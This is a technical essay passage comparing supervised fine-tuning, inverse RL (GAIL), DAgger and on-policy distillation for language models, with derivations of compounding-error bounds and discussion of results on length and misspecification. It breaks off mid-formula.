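# Whether inverse reinforcement learning improves language models through on-policy training or through recovered rewards

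## Two explanations for the advantage of inverse RL

Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) is a family of methods for learning from examples of expert behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for behavior, and searches for behavior that scores well. Inverse RL instead uses the expert's examples to fit both a reward under which those examples score well and a policy (a rule for acting) that does well on that reward. Researchers developed it for control problems, such as planning footsteps for a four-legged robot, and later applied it to language models.

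A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. After a first phase of training on a very large body of text, developers usually train it further on demonstrations: prompts paired with responses from an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each demonstrated token. Inverse RL often gets more out of the same demonstrations. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 demonstrations, and a grader model then preferred its answers to those of the starting model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. A further stage of inverse RL took the figure to 85.8%. (Inverse RL without the SFT stage reached only 72.1%, so the advantage is not automatic.)

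The extra stage changes two things at once, so it is hard to say why the stage helps. The model trains on text it generated itself (on-policy training), and it trains against a learned reward.

### Text generation as a decision process

The two methods are easier to compare if we treat text generation as a series of decisions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives an example in which the state is the text so far, "The color of the sky", and the action is the next token, "is". Appending the token gives the new state, "The color of the sky is", and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the length limit. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the state at step $t$ is $(x, y_{<t})$, the action is $y_t$, and the policy is the language model itself, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, with weights $\theta$.

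When a language model generates text, each transition only appends a token to the text so far. These transitions are deterministic and known in advance, unlike those of a robot on uneven ground. A developer can therefore produce as many rollouts (complete sampled outputs) as the computing budget allows without an expert, but has no scores for them. Sun concludes that learning from a fixed set of demonstrations is still an online problem for language models, since the learner can always try things out, even when nobody grades the attempts.

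SFT makes no use of this freedom. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. Each term measures how much probability the model gives to the expert's next token after the expert's own preceding text. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the model's, a measure that grows large when the model gives little probability to something the expert might write. Robotics researchers call the same procedure behavioral cloning. The model's own text never enters the state during training, whereas at generation time every state after the first token contains some. That mismatch goes by the name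 of exposure bias.

Inverse RL on demonstrations has two sets of weights to fit. In the form that Zeng and colleagues give for language models, the problem is

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\; y'\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y') \,\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward, $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The outer step adjusts the reward to widen the gap in reward between $y$ and $y'$. The inner step narrows the gap by moving the model toward outputs with high reward, while the last term keeps the model near a fixed reference model. Zeng and colleagues derive this as an approximation to a problem with the same likelihood objective as SFT, plus the constraint that the policy must be the best one for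 some reward. Inverse RL and SFT therefore share their data and, on this derivation, their objective, which makes the source of any advantage less obvious.

### One round of adversarial imitation

The best-known practical version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built around a classifier. The classifier, or discriminator, learns to separate demonstrations from the learner's outputs, and its score serves as the reward. For a language model, one round goes like this:

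1. Draw prompts from the demonstration set and sample a rollout for each from the current model.
2. Update the discriminator $D_\phi(x,y)$, the estimated probability that response $y$ is a demonstration, by increasing $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log D_\phi(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log(1 - D_\phi(x,y'))]$.
3. Score each rollout with the updated discriminator, for instance with $r = \log D_\phi(x,y')$.
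4. Update the model so that high-scoring rollouts become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely, with a limit on how far it may move in one step.

The next round starts with fresh rollouts. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite sign convention: their $D$ is high on the learner's samples, and $\log D$ is a cost that the policy minimizes.)

Suppose the demonstrations get straight to the point and the model opens every answer with a pleasantry. The discriminator learns to detect the pleasantry, answers without it score higher, and the model drops it. The discriminator then has to find another difference. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, describe this as a curriculum that pushes the discriminator from surface cues toward the properties that make an answer good. In their system the discriminator is itself a language model, and its probability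 is the only reward. One task was to edit a short program so that an arithmetic expression equals a target number. SFT on the reference answers solved about 45% of held-out problems. Adversarial training with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator did better, and after 4,000 steps it had also overtaken training against an exact checker.

Older results in simulated control look similar. On the hardest of the nine tasks Ho and Ermon tested, a walking humanoid, behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

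None of these comparisons can separate the effect of training on the model's own outputs from the effect of the learned reward. Moving from SFT to GAIL adds both, the first in step 1 of the round and the second in step 2.

Ho and Ermon were already ambivalent about the reward. They credited inverse RL's resistance to compounding error (one mistake leading to text or positions where further mistakes are more likely) to its cost function, which ranks whole trajectories rather than fitting single steps. But they also asked why anyone should learn a cost function if the aim is just to act like the expert. Their own proof gives the question some force, because it shows that running inverse RL and then reinforcement learning on the result amounts to matching the expert's distribution over states and actions. The cost function enters as a Lagrange multiplier, a set of weights that enforces the match.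 On that reading, the reward is only a means of training the policy and doesn't matter afterward.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations are easiest to test as claims about what would happen if one ingredient were missing.

If on-policy training explains the gain over SFT, the gain should remain when the learned reward is removed and the rollouts are kept, provided that the demonstrations still guide training in some other way. One option is DAgger, an older algorithm in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches.

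If the recovered reward explains the advantage, the gain should persist when one removes the model's own samples and fits the reward from demonstrations alone. The reward, held fixed, should also rank outputs well, including outputs that were not used to fit it. This second test is necessary because fitting a reward can improve the policy indirectly, for example by discouraging overfitting, even when the resulting reward is useless.

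There is also the possibility that each ingredient needs the other. A reward fitted without the model's current outputs may miss the mistakes that the model actually makes, and rollouts without a good reward are just ungraded text. Write $V_{ij}$ for performance, with $i = 1$ if the method is on-policy and $j = 1$ if it learns a reward. The interaction between the two ingredients is then

$$V_{11} - V_{10} - V_{01} + V_{00}.$$

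If $V_{10}$ comes close to $V_{11}$ while $V_{01}$ stays near the SFT score $V_{00}$, on-policy training explains the gain, and the reverse pattern favors the reward. If both single-ingredient methods stay near $V_{00}$, the gain comes from combining the ingredients and can't sensibly be divided between them. If each ingredient alone produces the full gain, the interaction is negative and a developer can choose the one that takes fewer resources.

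It is hard to remove the reward entirely, because something has to grade the rollouts. In a control, Wiliński and colleagues started from the SFT model and trained it on its own rollouts, graded by a plain average of another model's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no fitting to the demonstrations. The win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. So on-policy training is not enough by itself, and the grades must also carry information about what the expert does. This control doesn't show whether only a learned reward can provide that information.

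Methods exist for all four combinations. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) used an offline form of the IQLearn algorithm, which extracts a reward from the fixed demonstrations without sampling from the model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model generates rollouts without a demonstration in its prompt, and a copy of the model that does have one grades them.

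| | No separate learned reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Trains on fixed demonstrations** | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline IQLearn |
| **Trains on its own rollouts** | Self-distillation fine-tuning | GAIL |

The cells of the table are less distinct than they look. Shenfeld and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to maximizing an implicit reward, the log-ratio between the probabilities that the model gives with and without the demonstration. Whether that counts as a learned reward depends on the definition. The methods also differ in many ways besides the two ingredients, so one can't simply put scores from separate papers into the formula above.

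Current accounts mostly don't separate the two explanations. For example, one passage in the October 2026 review by Zeng and colleagues says that inverse RL reduces distribution shift, which is the on-policy explanation, and attributes this to "explicitly modeling the expert's reward function", which is the reward explanation. Elsewhere, the review recommends offline inverse RL as a strong alternative to SFT, even without sampling. But when it compares inverse RL with a method called SPIN, it says inverse RL should generalize better because of the text the model generates during the reinforcement learning step.

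SPIN samples answers from the current model and trains the model to favor the demonstrations over them, without a separate reward model. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the SFT model scored 5.37. After one iteration, SPIN scored 6.16 and inverse RL scored 6.33. After a second iteration, SPIN fell to 3.29, while inverse RL rose to 6.60.

SPIN and inverse RL differ in both their rewards and their sampling, and Zeng and colleagues report no run that varies only one. SPIN has an implicit reward, and it draws its samples once per iteration, while the reinforcement learning step of inverse RL keeps generating new ones. So although SPIN got about four fifths of the gain in the first iteration with no separate reward, that result can't safely be credited to on-policy data, nor can the second iteration's result be safely credited to the reward.

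### What turns on the answer

If inverse RL does recover a reward, the developer gets that reward as well as the model. Wiliński and colleagues note that SFT "does not recover an explicit objective that can be inspected". They built their own reward from eight measured properties of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, so anyone can see how each property affects the score. They also used the reward to pick the best of several candidate answers, with no further training. *IR$^3$* (2026) similarly argues that an implicit reward is bound up with the model's own log-probabilities, whereas an auditor can take a separate reward network apart, look for flaws and repair them. People could then compare the model's learned objective with what they want from it. However, many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so a single fitted reward may inspire more confidence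 than it deserves. This known problem is central to the method in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025).

If the advantage came only from on-policy training, the model would still be better, but the discriminator would contain nothing worth inspecting and could be discarded. Developers could also save some money, though the savings might be modest because rollouts account for much of the cost. On the smallest model in their comparison, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that an SFT update took 189 milliseconds, a GAIL update 451, and sampling a batch of text another 443. The batches differed in size, so the ratios are rough. Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, using one rollout per prompt where common reinforcement learning methods sample a whole group.

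The larger benefit may be avoiding unstable training. Wulfmeier and colleagues could stabilize GAIL on one family of models only by starting from an SFT checkpoint, and they found it very hard to stabilize at all on a second family.

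## Compounding errors and how on-policy training limits them

The case for on-policy training is older than language models and comes from robotics. Engineers found that a controller could predict an expert's actions accurately on held-out recordings and still perform badly when in control. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the car learns to brake whenever it has just braked, and after one mistaken touch of the brake it keeps braking.

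The argument that a learner should train on its own rollouts has four premises:

1. The learner makes some mistakes even in states that the demonstrations cover.
2. Its actions determine which states it reaches next.
3. Cloning limits the error rate only in states that the expert reached, so after a mistake the learner may do arbitrarily badly.
4. The expert could recover from the learner's mistakes, and can be asked how.

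The benefit of on-policy training depends largely on whether the learner can recover from its mistakes. If it can't, errors can compound, and training on the learner's own states does little to stop them.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitation gap of a cloned policy (how far it falls short of the expert) can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. The imitation gap is $J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert. Assume for simplicity that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the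 $T$ steps.

Start the clone and the expert in the same state. Until the clone first disagrees, the two go through the same states, so the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, $\epsilon$ tells us nothing about the clone's behavior. In the worst case it pays the full cost at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from there on, while the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up the possibilities gives

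$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip and the other counts the steps that a slip can ruin.

### A 500-token example

Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong on the expert's prefixes ($\epsilon = 0.001$) and writes 500-token answers. If each mistake affects only its own token, the expected number of wrong tokens per answer is $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$.

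Now suppose the first mistake spoils everything from there on. Token $t$ is good only if the model has made no mistake in the first $t$ tokens, which has probability $0.999^t$. The expected number of wrong tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{500}\left(1-0.999^t\right) \;=\; 500 - \frac{0.999\,(1-0.999^{500})}{0.001} \;\approx\; 500 - 393.2 \;\approx\; 107.$$

That is more than 200 times as many, from the same error rate. The average includes the roughly 61% of answers that contain no mistake; the rest lose about 271 tokens each. If answers grow to 1,000 tokens, the expected damage doubles to one token in the first case and more than triples to about 368 in the second.

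The bound $T^2\epsilon$ gives 250 for the 500-token answer, so it is loose here but of the right order. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an intermediate case from sequence prediction, due to Matti Kääriäinen, in which the wrong outputs add up on average to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\right).$$

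The same formula describes a process in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to correct it. With the numbers above, it gives about 92, so accidental recovery helps very little.

Real text presumably lies somewhere between the extremes. A misspelling rarely ruins what follows, while a wrong sign in a calculation often does. (Later work also questions whether the quadratic rate survives when cloning uses log loss, as SFT does.)

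### How DAgger collects the missing data

If the trouble is that the learner has no training in the states it actually reaches, the obvious remedy is to get some. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Roll out the current policy and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states. The learner's own action still decides where the rollout goes next, and the expert's action serves only as a label.
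4. Add the new pairs of states and labels to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning, then return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy did best on validation. For a language model, the label is how the expert would continue the model's own unfinished answer. If the model has just made an arithmetic error, a good label might be the start of a correction. An SFT dataset contains few such examples because experts seldom make the model's errors.

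Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some of the steps in early rounds. Otherwise, a poor first policy can fill the dataset with states that no later policy will visit.

To see what this achieves, consider a policy $\pi_{1:t}$ that follows the learner for the first $t$ steps and then hands over to the expert. With $t = 0$ it is the expert, and with $t = T$ it is the learner. Each increase in $t$ replaces one expert action with one learner action, so the imitation gap splits into $T$ pieces:

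$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[\,Q^*_t(s,\pi) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*)\,\big].$$

Here $d^t_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the learner reaches at step $t$, and $Q^*_t(s,\cdot)$ is the expected cost of taking one action in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish. The bracket is zero when the learner agrees with the expert and at most $u$ when it disagrees. The recoverability constant $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the expected cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the learner's error rate on the states it reaches is $\epsilon$, the gap is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$.

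The symbol $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states in the quadratic bound, but the error rate on the learner's states in $uT\epsilon$. Cloning directly reduces the error rate on the expert's states, but this does not guarantee a low rate on the learner's. If the 500-token model had an error rate of 0.001 on its own prefixes, and the expert could recover from any mistake after ten damaged tokens, the expected damage would be at most $10 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 5$ tokens.

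### The reduction to no-regret learning

It isn't obvious that DAgger reduces the learner's error on the states it visits, because each retraining changes the policy, and the new policy visits new states.

Ross and colleagues deal with this by borrowing from online learning, in which a learner picks a policy in each round and then suffers a loss. The learner's regret is its average loss minus that of the single policy that would have done best in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, however the losses change from round to round.

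Treat each round of DAgger as a round of this game, and let the loss in round $i$ be

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the error of a policy $\pi$ on the states that the current policy $\pi_i$ visits. The loss that $\pi_i$ itself suffers is then its error on its own states, which is the quantity we want to be small. After $N$ rounds, leaving aside any steps on which the expert had control,

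$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N,$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on all the states collected and $\gamma_N$ is the regret. Retraining on the whole collection amounts to a known strategy called Follow-the-Leader, which picks the policy that would have done best so far. It has no regret when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single minimum). So at least one of the policies must do nearly as well on its own states as the best single policy does on the whole collection. Put into the earlier bound, this gives a gap of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors.

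A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to language models, though it can still serve as a guide. The theorem would also require hundreds of rounds for a 500-token answer, even with $u = 1$, whereas Ross and colleagues ran 20 in their experiments. And $\epsilon_N$ may be large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, points out that the improved bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states. If a small model cannot imitate the expert in states reached through its own mistakes, having the right labels for those states helps it little.

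DAgger still did well in practice. In a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers, more laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so there were no examples of what to do when right up against one.

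The third task is closer to text. A classifier read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next. Supervised training, which always supplied the correct previous letter, reached 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, but the previous guess was only a small part of the classifier's input. When a language model writes a long answer, most of its input may be its own earlier output.

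### LOOP and CLIFF

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use two small decision problems to show when own-state training helps.

In LOOP, the aim is to spend as much time as possible in state $s_1$. The expert always goes there and never visits $s_2$, so a clone that slips into $s_2$ has no demonstration to follow and may keep choosing wrongly until the task ends. But the right action would take it straight back, so $u = 1$. DAgger suits this problem very well because once a rollout strays into $s_2$, the expert labels that state with the action that leads back, and the next policy can learn it. This lowers the bound from $T^2\epsilon$ to $T\epsilon$.

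In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the learner into a state that no action leads out of. A single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, so $u$ is of order $T$ and $uT\epsilon$ is again of order $T^2\epsilon$. The learner's rollouts add nothing useful here, because the expert already visits the states before the fall, and the expert's labels after the fall can't help the learner recover.

CLIFF also shows that the quadratic bound can be exact. With $T = 500$, a learner that errs only on the first step, with probability 0.5, has an average error rate of 0.001. Half of its rollouts lose all 500 steps, so the expected loss is 250, which equals $T^2\epsilon$. If the learner agrees with the expert at the bottom, where agreement no longer reduces the loss, its error rate on its own states is also 0.001. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such problems a constant error rate can leave a quadratic gap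 even when the learner can query the expert. To keep the gap linear, the learner's error rate has to fall as the task gets longer.

Recoverability also depends on how cost is defined. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ is at most 1 if the cost is disagreement with the expert, since one wrong action is then one disagreement. By that measure even CLIFF is recoverable, although a learner that falls off the cliff stays at the bottom.

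### Recovering from a bad start in text

On-policy distillation is the method in current use that most resembles DAgger. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies next-token probabilities at each point in the student's text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies the DAgger argument to text on two conditions, that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and that the learner keeps its error low on the states it visits.

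An experiment in *O²PD* (2026) comes close to measuring the mixed policy $\pi_{1:t}$ from the proof. A student with 1.7 billion parameters began answers to mathematics problems, and a teacher with 4 billion finished them. Working alone, the student solved 73.8% and the teacher 85.8%. The teacher's success rate fell as the student's part got longer. Some fall is inevitable, because the rate must drop to the student's own when the student writes the whole answer. But the result suggests that the teacher can't always recover from a bad start, and so that errors are harder to recover from in mathematical text than in LOOP.

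Part of the difficulty may lie with the teacher. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), the teacher first practices on the student's unfinished answers and is rewarded for reaching the right result. Students who then learned from it did better on average than students of an ordinary teacher. So $u$ depends on the teacher as well as the task, and a better teacher can lower it.

The theory also assumes that the expert's labels are right, but *DAgger* collects them in states that the expert would not have created, where the expert's judgment may be less reliable. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives evidence that this assumption can fail. When the student's text already contains an error, a teacher's predictions may carry the error forward. Training then moved the student closer to the teacher without making the student more accurate.

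### The need for an expert on call

DAgger is on-policy and learns no reward, so its successes count in favor of the on-policy explanation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried it on models that fix bugs in real software over many turns. A 30-billion-parameter model played the expert. Student and teacher took turns at random within each attempt, with the teacher's share shrinking over time, and the teacher labeled every state. The share of issues resolved on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, was as follows:

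| | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger with shared control | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat SFT at both sizes, though by only about 20 tasks for the smaller student. On-policy distillation is more strictly on-policy, since the student alone produces the rollouts, but it gained just 0.5 points over SFT at 4B. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak student's early attempts failing quickly, which leaves the teacher labeling states with little hope of recovery. The two methods also use different losses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of sharing control with the teacher. Still, the results suggest that training on recoverable states matters more than sampling everything from the student.

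Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's predictions diverged from the teacher's on the student's own rollouts. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, though ordinary overfitting to the teacher's attempts could cause a similar rebound.

These results count against a claim in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) that traditional DAgger cannot be used directly for such agents. The paper's reasons still justify caution, because many actions can be judged right or wrong only much later, and DAgger treats the teacher's label as correct at every step.

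The learner does not always need an expert it can query during training. Spencer and colleagues note that if the learner can represent the expert's policy and has enough data, cloning can drive $\epsilon$ to zero, leaving no errors to compound. They found that plain cloning did very well on the field's common benchmarks, including those of Ho and Ermon, when they didn't restrict the kind of model. Cloning's poor results on the humanoid may therefore be weak evidence about compounding errors. In a middle case, the learner can't copy the expert perfectly, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the learner does. A simulator and stored demonstrations can then be enough for a gap of order $T\epsilon$. Spencer and colleagues consider queries unavoidable only when the learner reaches states that the expert never visits.

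Developers can easily query the expert when it is another model they can run. Human experts would have to read many unfinished model answers and write a continuation for each, then repeat this after every round of training. A fixed set of demonstrations allows neither, because it only shows how the expert continued their own text, not how they would continue the model's. Inverse RL still uses the model's rollouts, but replaces the missing expert continuations with a learned reward.

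## Whether the compounding-error argument applies to text

Only one premise of the compounding-error argument automatically holds for language models, namely that every token a model writes becomes part of its next state. It is less clear that a model with a low error rate on the expert's text can still have a high error rate on its own text. If it can't, SFT has no compounding problem for on-policy training to solve. It is also unclear whether a model can recover after making an error.

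### SFT already fits whole answers

SFT appears to fit one token at a time, but its loss also measures the fit of complete answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The forward KL divergence splits up in the same way. If $P^*$ is the expert's distribution over whole answers to a prompt and $P_\theta$ is the model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P_\theta) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

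The right-hand side is the SFT loss, up to a constant. The left-hand side compares the model with the expert on complete answers. If the left-hand side reaches zero, the model writes every answer exactly as often as the expert does, so it never produces a prefix that the expert wouldn't and has no exposure bias.

So exposure bias has to come from whatever keeps the loss above its minimum, which could be too few demonstrations, a model class that doesn't contain the expert's policy, or an optimizer that stops short of the best fit. When the fit is imperfect, the choice of divergence also matters, because it affects which errors the model makes. Forward KL penalizes a model only indirectly for giving probability to text the expert would never write, because doing so leaves less probability for the expert's text.

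The loss already accounts for the chance that the model leaves the expert's path, but not for the damage afterward. Consider the 500-token model from the previous section, and suppose the expert has exactly one answer to each prompt and the model gives each token of that answer a probability of 0.999. The total loss is $500 \times (-\ln 0.999) \approx 0.5$, so the chance of reproducing the whole answer is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, the same 61% of flawless answers as before.

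More generally, if the total loss for such an expert is $L$, at most a fraction $L$ of the model's answers differ from the expert's. The imitation gap is then at most $RL$, where $R$ is the largest total reward an answer can receive. With a reward of up to 1 per token ($R = T$) and an error rate of $\epsilon$ per token ($L \approx T\epsilon$), this gives the quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$ again. The bound is therefore right for a fixed $\epsilon$, but it grows quadratically with answer length only if $\epsilon$ stays fixed as answers get longer.

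### How the error changes with length

It need not stay fixed, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved for cloning with log loss, the loss that SFT uses. Assume that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner could choose. With $n$ complete demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

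$$\text{imitation gap} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ doesn't appear. The proof follows whole answers rather than single tokens:

1. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an answer. Disagreement can cost at most $R$, so the gap is at most $R\rho$.
2. $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner is writing, because until the first disagreement they write the same text. This removes the mismatch between the expert's prefixes and the learner's.
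3. $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over answers, a measure that is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they never overlap.
4. Log loss on complete demonstrations amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the answer distribution, which keeps that squared distance below $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

The older analysis bounded the error per token and then multiplied by the number of tokens a mistake could ruin. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the answer contains any mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly over the text, the per-token error $\epsilon$ then falls in proportion to $1/T$.

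The corresponding bound for DAgger is of order $uT\log|\Pi|/n$. (Foster and colleagues write $\mu$ for $u$ and $H$ for $T$.) With a reward for each token, $R = T$, and the bound for plain cloning matches DAgger's at $u = 1$. With a single score of 0 or 1 for the whole answer, $R = 1$, and the cloning bound does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states, two actions and $u = 1$ in which no algorithm can get the gap below order $T/n$, even by querying the expert.

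These results require $\log|\Pi|$ to stay constant as $T$ grows, which is plausible for a transformer because it uses the same weights at every position. If each step had its own separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$, the quadratic rate would return for per-token rewards, and DAgger would regain its advantage.

The bound is also of little use for estimating the size of the gap in practice. A model with 3 billion 16-bit weights has $\log|\Pi| \approx 33$ billion, so with the 4,000 demonstrations that Wiliński and colleagues used, the bound is far above $R$ and therefore uninformative. This count is crude, since fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and explores few of the possible weight settings. Still, the theorem is better evidence about how errors scale with length than about how many errors a model will make.

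### Human text and the bracket experiment

Human writers are not deterministic. Asked the same question twice, a person will give two different answers. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} \;+\; R\log n\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices change the expected reward. An expert who picks at random between equally good phrasings has $\sigma^2 = 0$, and the first term disappears. But people also vary in how good their answers are, and then the first term dominates. Halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, where halving the second takes roughly twice as many.

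If the whole answer gets a single score, the bound still doesn't depend on $T$, because $\sigma^2$ is at most $R^2$. If each token gets its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can query the expert. That number grows only in proportion to $T$ if no single token can change the expected total reward by more than a constant. This condition is a two-sided version of requiring $u$ to be small, so recoverability helps ordinary SFT as well as DAgger.

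In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each imitator the same architecture as its expert, so the model class was certain to include the expert. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap stayed about the same or shrank as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled to keep $R$ constant. The language task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. Expert and imitator were small GPT-2-style transformers, and an answer scored 1 if valid and 0 otherwise.

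Here the gap did grow with length for a given number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because longer strings require a more complex policy. The product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, which they used as a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with length. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem, in which $\log|\Pi|$ can rise with the difficulty of the task, but the proxy is too rough to support it strongly. If they are right and longer answers generally need a more complex policy, SFT will still get worse with length, even though errors don't compound in the classical sense.

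Querying the expert can still help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task where the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and a simple second action can repair a poor first one. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which takes more demonstrations the more complicated it is. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the repair from a few episodes.

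### When the model cannot represent the expert

The strongest reply to Foster and colleagues is that a language model often can't represent its expert, a problem researchers call misspecification. The obvious case is a small model trained on a large model's answers, and a model trained on human writing is probably another.

A made-up example shows how it brings compounding errors back. Suppose each prompt has one correct 500-token answer and SFT can choose between only two models:

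- Model A reproduces the expert perfectly on 99.9% of prompts. On the rest it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 0.37. Its average total loss is about 0.50.
- Model B gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.9991 on every prompt. Its total loss is about 0.45.

SFT picks B because log loss penalizes A's rare but severe errors so heavily that B's loss is lower. But B has small flaws everywhere, and they add up over 500 tokens. As a result, B makes at least one mistake in 36% of its answers, compared with only 0.1% for A. If the expert itself were among the choices, its loss would be zero and SFT would pick it.

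How bad this can get is the subject of work by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They ask for guarantees of the form

$$D^2(\text{learned model}, \text{expert}) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D^2(\pi,\text{expert}) \;+\; \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows},$$

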